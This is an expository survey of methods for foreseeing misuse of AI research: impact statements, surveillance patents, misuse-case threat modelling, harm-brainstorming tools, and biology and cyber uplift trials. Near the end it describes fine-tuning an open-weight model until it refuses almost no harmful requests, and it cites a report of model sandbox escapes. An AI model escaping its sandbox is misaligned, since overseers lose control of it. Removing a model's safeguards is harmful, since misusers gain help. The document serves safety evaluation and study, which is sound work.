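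Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 broader impact statements and grouped their contents into themes. Some authors described effects on particular people in detail, such as how an algorithm might affect parole decisions. Others named a broad field of application without explaining the effect, or said that consequences depended on the use and were therefore hard to discuss. The consequences of every general-purpose component depend on its use, so this does not excuse an author from naming two or three likely uses.

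The length and vocabulary of a statement don't show how often authors name a specific misuse. The best available count comes from research on AI agents that attack computer systems, a field where misuse is hard to overlook. Security teams use these agents to find weaknesses before criminals do. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on such agents. In 57% of the papers, the authors recognised that their work had dual uses. Only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, or 33% if general advice on defence is included.

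In the other 43% of papers, which did not mention the danger, some authors may have thought it too obvious to state, and some may have taken precautions without saying so. Authors did not release their code for 43% of the papers, which *Recognition Without Mitigation* treats as a possible safeguard in its most generous estimate. Even so, 48% of the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use reported no countermeasure.

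The NeurIPS requirement lasted one year. In 2021 the organisers replaced it with a checklist, so authors no longer had to write a separate statement. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* shows that the 2024 version includes a question on whether a paper discusses negative effects on society, with guidance to consider intentional misuse as well as accidents. A separate question covers safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse.

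Under the guidance, authors should report a harmful application if there is a direct path to it. Its examples resemble the cases of the optimisation method and the face-swapping library. Someone who improves an image generator should mention disinformation, but someone who develops a generic optimisation algorithm need not mention that it could speed up the training of deepfake models. This is a sensible way to limit the work, but authors must decide for themselves what counts as direct.

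An author can complete the checklist without considering misuse. In its checklist, *IRCAN* (2024), a paper on making language models rely more on the text they are given, states that the method has no negative social impact "when our methods are used as intended and function properly". This answer leaves out the misuse that the guidance asks about. One example can't show how common such answers are. The instruction to consider misuse was still in the checklist in November 2026, as *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) shows.

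NeurIPS also introduced ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for ethics experts to examine. According to the programme chairs, 13 papers out of more than 9,000 submissions received such a review. The chairs rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as a fuller discussion of risks or the removal of a dataset. Ethics review could therefore change what authors published, but it rarely did. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement but might reject one on ethical grounds, so an author who frankly described a serious misuse might have worried about drawing attention to it.

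The statements were also limited by how little effort went into them. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. The majority spent less than two hours on their statement. Ashurst and colleagues found some thoughtful statements and caution against judging the idea by its first year, when authors had little guidance and few examples to follow.

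### From vision papers to surveillance patents

Later patents show what other people wanted to do with the research, beyond what its authors were willing to say in their statements. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Kalluri and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers from the main computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

A team of six first read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. They found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people, a category that included images of homes, offices and streets. More narrowly, 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents involved data about human bodies and body parts. The team then listed words that indicated surveillance, checked a sample of ten patents for each word, and searched the whole collection for those words.

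Of the papers from the 1990s that later patents cited, 50% had at least one citing patent that contained a word on the list. For papers from the 2010s, the share was 79%. The number of such papers rose from about 330 to about 1,840.

The growth is real, but Kalluri and colleagues define "surveillance" broadly, as any gathering of data that someone could connect to people. A patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians could meet that definition, as could one for tracking demonstrators. The counting rule also makes a paper more likely to count as a surveillance paper when more patents cite it. If each patent had an independent 30% chance of containing a word on the list, a paper with one citing patent would have a 30% chance of counting, while a paper with five would have an 83% chance. If later papers were each cited by more patents, the rule alone would produce part of the rise from 50%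 to 79%.

Even with these reservations, the pattern suggests that a vision researcher who expects companies to build on a new method should also expect some of them to use it to observe people. Many researchers could see this without statistics, because they had tested their methods on pictures of people. One paper in the sample described its task as classifying objects and never mentioned humans in the text, but the small labels in its first figure included "person sitting".

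An author may foresee that kind of use without being able to foresee a particular harm. The author can't tell from the pattern whether the eventual customer will be a car maker, a shop or a secret police force, and whether the use is wrong depends on which it is. The pattern is also of limited help in choosing what to work on, because in 69% of subfields most of the papers that patents cited had led to surveillance patents.

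Patents don't show whether an invention was later used. Companies patent many inventions they never sell, sometimes only to stop a competitor from using them. A patent may also cite earlier work without relying on it, and surveillance may take place without leaving a patent. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the research literature leaves out classified work and unpublished work by industry. To find out whether people used a detector to watch a neighbourhood, researchers would need purchase records, court cases or the system itself.

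### Developers who quit or held something back

Abeba Birhane, a co-author of the study, suggested in an announcement from Trinity College Dublin that vision researchers could exercise a right to conscientious objection. Joseph Redmon, who created the YOLO object detector, had already done so. In February 2020, during an online discussion of the new NeurIPS impact statements, he wrote that he had stopped doing computer-vision research. He had loved the work, but "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore".

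Other developers released two successors to his detector within four months, including the version from Ultralytics. Redmon's departure ended his part in the work, which may have been reason enough to leave, but it did little to slow the technology because the method and the code were already public. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had tried to act earlier, before publication. Ruster quotes a 1947 letter in which Wiener said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

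Developers can sometimes stop a particular use of their work without quitting. After employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to supply the American military with AI that could help drones find targets. Widder and colleagues point out that the decision was politically difficult but easy to carry out, because Google had one identifiable customer and could let the contract expire. An engineer told Widder and Nafus that a client wanted her team to track the movements of garment workers. She had watched footage of people working from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team refused less openly, by giving the project low priority until the client withdrew.

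A developer can also hold back part of a component. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, citing the risk that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and published the last one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave outsiders time to study the smaller versions. It is harder to tell whether the delay prevented any misuse, because nobody knows how people would have misused the full model in those nine months.

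Another of the 27 interviewees worked on tools for face detection, which finds a face in an image without identifying the person. His team removed parts of the tools that would have made it too easy to turn a detector into a system for recognising individuals. He accepted that the change only made this harder, and that people could still train a recognition model themselves. Unlike Redmon, the team could keep working on the component and still act on the misuse it foresaw. The interview contains no evidence of how many people the extra work deterred.

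## Experiments with tools for foreseeing misuse

The face-detection team recognized, without being asked, what others might build from its tools. Many developers think about misuse only when asked, so researchers have tried to develop methods for prompting them. The oldest methods come from security engineers, who assume from the start that some people will want to do damage.

### Misuse cases and threat modelling

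Software designers often begin with use cases, short descriptions of what someone wants to do with a system, such as ordering goods from an online shop. Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, describe the reverse. A misuse case is a sequence of actions that ends in a loss for the organisation or for someone else with a stake in the system. The person who starts it is a mis-actor. The work goes in this order:

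1. The team lists the ordinary users and what they want, leaving security aside, because a system with no uses has no misuses either.
2. It adds the likely mis-actors and their goals, as precisely as it can. "Competitor" is a better entry than "crook" because it suggests a motive.
3. It works out which ordinary functions each misuse relies on. Someone can overload the shop, for example, just by using its normal functions too much.

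A full description also covers the mis-actor's skill, the conditions the misuse depends on, the worst outcome, and the points at which someone could prevent or detect it. Sindre and Opdahl advise teams to put off choosing a defence but to consider early whether each function is worth having. An optional function that makes a dangerous misuse possible will also need protection, so the team may do better to drop it.

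Misuse cases are one way to build a threat model. In STRIDE, Microsoft's method of threat modelling, designers check each part of a system for six kinds of threat, such as someone posing as another user or tampering with data. Nearly all of these are attacks on the system itself. Designers could review a face-swapping library this way and find no threats, because a blackmailer can use the library without attacking it. Misuse cases suit components better because they start from a person's goal and the ordinary function that person would use to achieve it.

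*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports an experiment with practitioners at their own workplace. Attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it, tended to help people identify more threats overall. But misuse cases helped them identify more threats associated with the early stages of development, when a team can still change what it is building.

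Specialists in AI risk have borrowed from this work. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) recommends that developers identify unintended uses and misuses. It cites a web-security group's instructions for writing "abuse cases" as an example of the desired detail, but warns that very detailed guidance for one industry may be useless in another.

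### A worked example: voice cloning

Suppose a small team plans a component that reads any text aloud in the voice of a person whose recording the user supplies. Its honest users would include game studios with contracted actors and people about to lose their voices to illness. The team might fill in a table like this one.

| Mis-actor | Goal | Function needed | Existing substitutes | Design choice that would matter |
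|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster posing as a relative | Money | Cloning someone who has not agreed to it | Text messages, other cloning tools | Make the speaker take part, for example by reading out a random sentence |
| Harasser who knows the victim | Humiliation | The same | Edited recordings, other cloning tools | The same, plus a way for victims to report fakes |
| Political deceiver | Misled voters | Cloning a public figure from broadcasts | Impressionists, edited recordings, other cloning tools | Refuse well-known voices and mark the audio as synthetic |
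| Intruder | Access to an account protected by a voice check | A close match in live conversation | Stolen passwords, deceiving the staff | Leave out live conversation |

All four mis-actors need to clone the voice of someone who is not cooperating, and most honest users don't. The team could therefore remove the ability to clone from arbitrary recordings, though this would exclude patients who have already lost their voices and have only old tapes. It might offer the function to those patients after checking their identity. But these measures work only if the team hosts the component, because anyone who downloads the code and weights can delete the random sentence. The team has to decide how to release the component before it can rely on anything in the last column.

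The column on substitutes is the easiest to fill in carelessly. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) criticises researchers who trained a model to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The researchers said that governments were already doing this but offered no support for the claim, so they may have introduced the technique when they meant to expose it. A team that lists "other cloning tools" as substitutes should name the tools and try them.

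The playbook's checklist recommends that developers write down specific harmful uses before they do any technical work, which is good advice here. It also recommends releasing the code or model so that the public can look for unethical uses. Releasing a voice cloner would be a mistake, because fraudsters could download it too.

### Trials of harm-imagining tools up to 2024

A team can fill in such a table and still miss important misuses. Several tools are meant to help people think of a wider range of misuses, and researchers have tested some of them.

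*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool on five hypothetical systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as screening job applicants or scanning employees' emails for toxic language. For each system, the tool paired every affected group with every type of system error to produce unfinished stories, along the lines of "the system wrongly rejected you, and you may be harmed because". The language model GPT-3 and 98 paid online workers completed the stories, giving 4,113 answers, of which the researchers judged only 7% meaningless. For the email scanner, the workers and the model together named about 19 kinds of harm per affected group, compared with about 14 from either alone.

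The gain from combining the two sources is less impressive than it sounds, because a pooled list always contains at least as many kinds of harm as either source's list alone. A fairer test would have compared the pooled answers with an equal number from one source. Nine specialists in responsible AI also looked through the results and said they found harms they would not have thought of.

AHA! was also a poor test of foreseeing misuse because its stories specified how people would use the system's output. According to a footnote, the stories in early trials left this open, and both the workers and GPT-3 responded by describing problematic uses. The researchers rewrote the stories because they wanted to study the consequences of errors. The first version might have been better for studying misuse. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 publicly reported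 incidents and found that malicious use was a prevalent cause of harm, though it warns that the reports are probably not representative.

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) report a more controlled study of a tool of the same name. The tool sits inside the software people use to write instructions for a language model. It displays news of related incidents, along with possible uses, affected people and harms generated by another language model. The 42 participants, recruited at Google, first had ten minutes to list the harms of an email summariser without help. Next, a third of them used Farsight to examine a toxicity classifier, a third used a reduced version, and a third used a written guide based on existing resources. Finally, they all listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

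Farsight's users named 2.4 more harms on the last task than on the first, and users of the reduced version named 3.0 more. The guide's users did not improve. Both versions of the tool also had a stronger influence than the guide on whether people considered misuse. But the last task came straight after the practice and closely resembled the first, so the improvement might not last or carry over to a very different product.

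Raters judged the harms people named after using the tool to be no more likely or severe than those they named before. That result means little, because the raters hardly agreed. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Teams can also use a written form instead of software. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), teams in a classroom filled in one of three existing assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot. The study concluded that such forms can help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them.

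### Language models as members of the team

Language models play a larger role in newer studies. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, put 54 people into ten workshops, some with an assistant built on GPT-4.1 and some without. The teams listed benefits, risks and remedies for either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donated kidneys. Five paid raters, from a pool of people working in law or AI engineering, then scored each item.

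For the chatbot, the assisted teams produced 48% more items, which were rated higher for plausibility and several other qualities but not for novelty. Most of the extra items were benefits and remedies. The assisted teams listed 96 risks and the unassisted ones 80, a difference of only 20%, which is weak evidence with so few teams. For the kidney system the numbers were 46 and 42, and the ratings mostly did not improve. Govers and colleagues suggest that the model was less useful where deep expertise matters. They also noticed that the risks it produced mainly concerned technical limitations like its own, whereas people thought more about society and the long term.

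*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) used language models to find precedents for a proposed product. The system ranks 2,034 past incidents by their relevance to the product, taking account of features such as the technology, the users and the kind of output. For an email marketing tool, it retrieved a case of misuse in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. This is plainly a better warning than the result of a simpler search, which compared only the wording of the descriptions and returned a case in which a voice assistant had suggested a dangerous challenge.

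GPT-4o judged the system's choice better than the simpler search's in 86% of 246 comparisons, but GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the system. One of the researchers checked 50 of the comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which gives the result some support, though the researcher was not neutral. In a separate study, 21 people rated their own risk plans higher after using the system. The study had no control group, so some of them may have improved their plans simply by spending longer on them.

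Neither study used a leading model of 2026. A stronger model would probably write more plausible scenarios and might do better on kidneys. But neither study examined whether plausible scenarios come true, and using a stronger model would not answer that question.

### How to test foresight

RiskLens comes closest to testing predictions over time. Tang and colleagues trained their system on data up to October 2024, then tried it on products that appeared during the next 20 months. It won 85% of comparisons, but GPT-4o was again judging whether an old incident seemed relevant to a new product. Nobody checked whether the new products later caused similar incidents.

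All these trials share a weakness. They count imagined harms or ask people or models to rate them, and a tool can do well on both measures by producing fluent stories about things that never happen. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of 136 documented failures of chatbots and similar products, similarly argues that theoretical risk frameworks may overemphasise some risks and overlook others.

Security researchers can use stricter measures. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE and counted the valid threats they found per hour. According to *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), the study also measured precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall, the share of correct threats that participants found. Measuring recall requires a complete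 list of the correct threats. Experts can draw one up for a fixed software design, but for a voice cloner the list depends on what people later decide to do with it.

A proper test would therefore have to wait for events, and it would need three things.

- Dated predictions. Before release, each team states how likely each misuse is within a set period, such as a year, and someone outside the team keeps the answers.
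- A fixed list of outcomes, worded so that a stranger could tell whether each one has happened. "Erosion of trust" would not do. "A news report or court record of someone using this component to impersonate a relative for money" would.
- A scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. The Brier score, for example, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

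Suppose the voice-cloning team gives a 90% chance to fraud against relatives, 60% to a fake of a national politician and 20% to a break-in through a voice check. If the first two happen and the third doesn't, the team scores (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.07. Someone who answered 50% every time would do worse, at 0.25. Three outcomes are far too few to separate skill from luck, so the test would need many components. It would also need a harder baseline than answering 50%, such as a forecaster who predicts whatever happened with the last few voice cloners. If teams with a tool can't beat that baseline, the tool has added little foresight.

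In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people and a language model judged whether reported incidents matched a harm defined in advance. Average agreement between people, again on the kappa scale, was 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving vehicles and 0.68 for harms involving chatbots. The model agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other, although suspiciously perfect agreement in one pairing may have inflated the chatbot result. The tasks differ, but people evidently find it much easier to agree on whether something happened than on how likely an imagined harm is, which Farsight's raters had to judge.

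Some difficulties would remain. Scoring predictions against a fixed list gives no credit for spotting a misuse that nobody put on it, so someone must also record misuses that the list missed. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a large collection of incidents and found that more than a third of the incidents fell outside the ranking's scope. A team that foresees a misuse and prevents it would also look wrong, because the misuse would never happen. This is a reason to have people who don't control the design make the predictions. And researchers who test a language model on past components must make sure its training data ends before the misuse began, because otherwise the model may repeat what was in that data instead of making a prediction.

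### Long lists, blind spots and false confidence

Even a tool that predicts harms well could fail to help. The specialists who reviewed AHA!'s output warned that it might replace thinking up harms with reading through them. This objection is serious because there were roughly 800 answers for each scenario, and a volunteer who maintains a library alone would probably read only a small fraction of them.

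Assessing risk early seems to help. In a comparison with industrial experts, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) found that participants who assessed risk at the start identified twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until the end. The early group also discussed in detail whether an attack was feasible. The late group found more medium and low-priority threats and finished sooner, though productivity did not differ.

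If thousands of teams consult the same model, they will tend to overlook the same misuses. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) treats the range of harms that different models identify as something to measure before anyone relies on the models. In the AHA! study, online workers gave more examples of legal and reputational harm, while GPT-3 gave more examples of unequal access to services and money, which is a reason to ask both. Participants in Govers and colleagues' workshops preferred to come up with their own ideas before consulting the model, which may also keep them from copying its omissions.

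The same workshops provide the best evidence of false confidence. On five-point scales, people in the assisted chatbot teams reported less anxiety than those in unassisted teams (1.8 against 2.5) and more willingness to use the chatbot or recommend it to friends and family (2.7 against 2.0). They had listed more remedies, so some of the relief may have been reasonable. But nobody had built the remedies, and the chatbot was as dangerous as before. Participants also said they became less critical of the model's suggestions when time was short. The kidney teams showed no such change in confidence.

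### Whether any design changed

None of these trials measured a change to a real product. Several Farsight users discussed remedies without prompting, such as letting people appeal when the toxicity classifier removed their posts, and one said the exercise would make them reconsider whether to continue. But the researchers had supplied the classifier, so the participants had no design of their own to change. Better evidence comes from two cases outside the trials. The drug-discovery company decided to restrict its software after a conference invitation led it to think about misuse, and the face-detection team removed parts of its tools. Neither case involved a control group or any of the software tested in the trials.

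A list of harms also has to reach someone able and willing to act on it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises an argument that impact assessments work only if an outside forum can compel developers to make changes. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) addresses developers who think responsible AI has nothing to do with their work and so would never open a tool for foreseeing misuse.

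Researchers could measure changes in design without waiting years for misuse to occur. They could recruit teams that are about to release components, give a random half of them a tool, and compare what each team planned with what it published. Sindre and Opdahl's method would make the comparison easier, because it links each defence to the misuse that prompted it. The researchers should also ask teams to explain their decisions, since a team that finds three free substitutes for its voice cloner may have considered misuse carefully and still have good reason to change nothing.

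## Tests of how much a model helps a misuser

Once a model exists, its makers can test whether it would make any of its likely misuses easier, which they can't learn just by listing them. In a capability test, they give the model tasks that a misuser would need done, such as finding a flaw in a program, and score what it produces. In an uplift trial, they give such tasks to people, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results.

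The voice-cloning team could do both on a small scale. It could play real and cloned recordings to listeners and count how often they mistake the clones for real recordings. It could then ask volunteers to imitate a consenting colleague's voice, half using the new component and half using the free tools the team had listed as substitutes. Most published tests, though, concern the use of large language models for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

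Developers can cheaply repeat a capability test on every version of a model, but the test doesn't involve a human user. A novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, describes uplift trials as increasingly important because many capability tests are close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too near the top for the tests to distinguish them.

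*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers on human performance use "uplift" for any measurable gain from AI, without implying harm. Safety researchers use the word for help to misusers, but they have to measure it with harmless tasks. A large gain on a harmless laboratory task therefore suggests that the model could help misusers, but it also measures what honest students would lose if the maker restricted the model.

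### A laboratory trial, step by step

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with work in a real biology laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

1. The researchers chose participants who resembled the misuser in their threat model, a novice working without human help. They recruited 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.
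2. They formed a comparison group at random. Some 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while 76 had the internet alone, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. The gap between the groups therefore measures what the models add to search engines and videos. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.
3. They replaced the dangerous activity with a harmless proxy, a set of five laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions.
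4. They fixed the main outcome in advance, which was whether a person completed the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.
5. They worked out how many people they needed. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. Detecting a difference that large with 90% power takes about 75 people per group.

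Only five of the 76 participants with just the internet completed the core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had models (5.2%). With so few successes, the trial had much less statistical power than planned. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Novices with models succeeded at 0.79 times the rate of those without them, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true ratios that fit the data) of 0.24 to 2.62. This is evidence against mid-2025 models tripling the success of similar novices on similar tasks, but the data are consistent with both a doubling and no effect.

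Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had fixed in advance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

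A null result also applies only to the people, models and tasks in the trial. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and its materials, which a real misuser would have to obtain. But their participants had only four hours of training in using language models, so a more practised user might have got more help from the models.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that trials like this should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. It recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. By the standard formula, detecting a doubling of the odds of success in Hong and colleagues' trial with that power would take roughly 550 people per group, about seven times the trial's actual size. Developers are unlikely to run an eight-week laboratory trial that large for each new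 model, so when success is rare, small effects will usually go undetected.

### Biology trials from GPT-4 to Mythos 5.1

Most biology trials have used written or computer-based tasks, which are much cheaper. RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI published early ones in January 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists later trials, including one Anthropic ran in 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for the model Claude Mythos Preview reported a trial with trained biologists.

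| Trial | Models | People | Task | Result with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Two unnamed models of 2023 | 12 teams of three | Plan an attack on paper | No significant difference in how workable experts found the plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Answer written questions | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
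| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Novices | Plan how to acquire a weapon | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 novices | Do laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | 57 novices | Solve problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
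| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 biologists with the model, 6 without | Write a laboratory protocol | Significantly better protocols, but none complete |

Researchers who test many outcomes usually demand stronger evidence for each, since chance alone will produce some apparent effects. OpenAI corrected its results in this way, and critics including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction was too strict for a safety test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends publishing results both with and without the correction.

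Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did far better with models than without, but novices in the laboratory, using models of the same generation, showed no clear gain. The tasks probably explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' participants answered questions of a kind that models already answer well, and models working alone often outscored the people using them. A laboratory novice also has to recognise healthy cells and keep samples clean. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this is weak evidence about whether a novice with a model could replace an expert.

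In Anthropic's 2026 trial, biologists had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a known virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. The groups were small, and an earlier group using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain part of the difference. A difference of one or two errors is therefore weak evidence that one model helps more than another.

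*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports a far larger trial, with 527 teams and 67 experts who scored the work without knowing which teams had used a model. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found overall uplift below the threshold of concern, though that result depends on where the researchers set the threshold. Biology was the area of least concern, although developers devote most of their testing effort to it.

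Anthropic changed its thresholds during 2026. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. In April, a model met the higher one, which concerns new weapons, if it could "significantly help" capable teams. Anthropic admitted that many models already met this definition if it was read literally. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than in earlier judgments and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. By September, a model had to be able to replace scarce human experts to meet the higher threshold. The new wording is closer to what Anthropic said it had always meant, but a finding that a model is below the threshold now gives less assurance than it would have under April's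 definition.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, applied the new wording. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but judged that it had not reached the higher one. Biology experts gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Ratings from a handful of experts who disagree this much would not show a small change from one model to the next.

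The company also ran an exercise with an openly beneficial task, protecting crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Each of the five teams paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, and graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of the general biologists. No team worked without the model, so the exercise does not measure uplift. But seven of the nine participants who answered thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

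None of these later tests repeats the laboratory trial with a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues' result is a good reason to doubt that high scores on written tests translate directly into laboratory skill, but it is a poor guide to how much a current model would help.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic now focuses on whether models can replace or speed up experts, because it already assumes they can help people with basic training. That is prudent for a company that hosts its model and can add safeguards. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights would still need to know how much the model helps novices.

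### Cyberattacks in simulation

Computer attacks need no laboratory work, so a model can attempt the whole task itself and a capability test can more closely resemble the real activity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses a set of short tasks and some simulated company networks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The slightly older GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about half the time.

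AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes attacks by models on simulated networks. One attack requires 32 steps. A late version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the attack on a second network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending these networks, and each attack began with the intruder already inside, so the results do not show that the models could break into a well-defended network.

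By September 2026 developers were reporting greater cyber capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyber capability. With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic called Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 its strongest models for cyber tasks. In November the company reported that Mythos 5.2 was better still at finding vulnerabilities, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026).

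An uplift trial can show who benefits from a model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for AISI with 157 people of different skill levels, half of whom could use AI. Most of the gains from AI were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for more technical participants. It helped novices most with getting started. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and refusals slowed people down.

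Aguirre and colleagues used models from 2025 in their trial, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and finished collecting data in January 2026. RAND published the results on 28 May, the month after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. A novice using a model that can complete a simulated attack by itself may need much less skill than the trial's participants did. Capability tests are easier to keep current with new releases than trials with human participants.

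### Testing open weights as a determined misuser would

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to test more than the version it will release, because other people can change that version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before it released these open models in August 2025. The first was whether a hostile group could adapt the larger model until it reached the company's "High" level of danger in biology or cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

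*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of how much an open-weight model could help a misuser. OpenAI assumed a misuser with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this misuser, OpenAI trained the model further until it refused almost no harmful requests, and separately trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not publish the altered versions.

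The altered model generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High level. It outscored o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. Compared with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, it was usually the best at biology, but on most tests some existing open model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add a small amount of biological capability, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

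The company did not give rival open models the same extra training as its own, so it underestimated what a misuser could already do with them and probably overstated the marginal risk of its own model. It also chose the misuser's assumed budget, the tests and the threshold, and it had an interest in releasing the model. Publishing the method lets outsiders challenge these choices, and open weights let them repeat much of the work.

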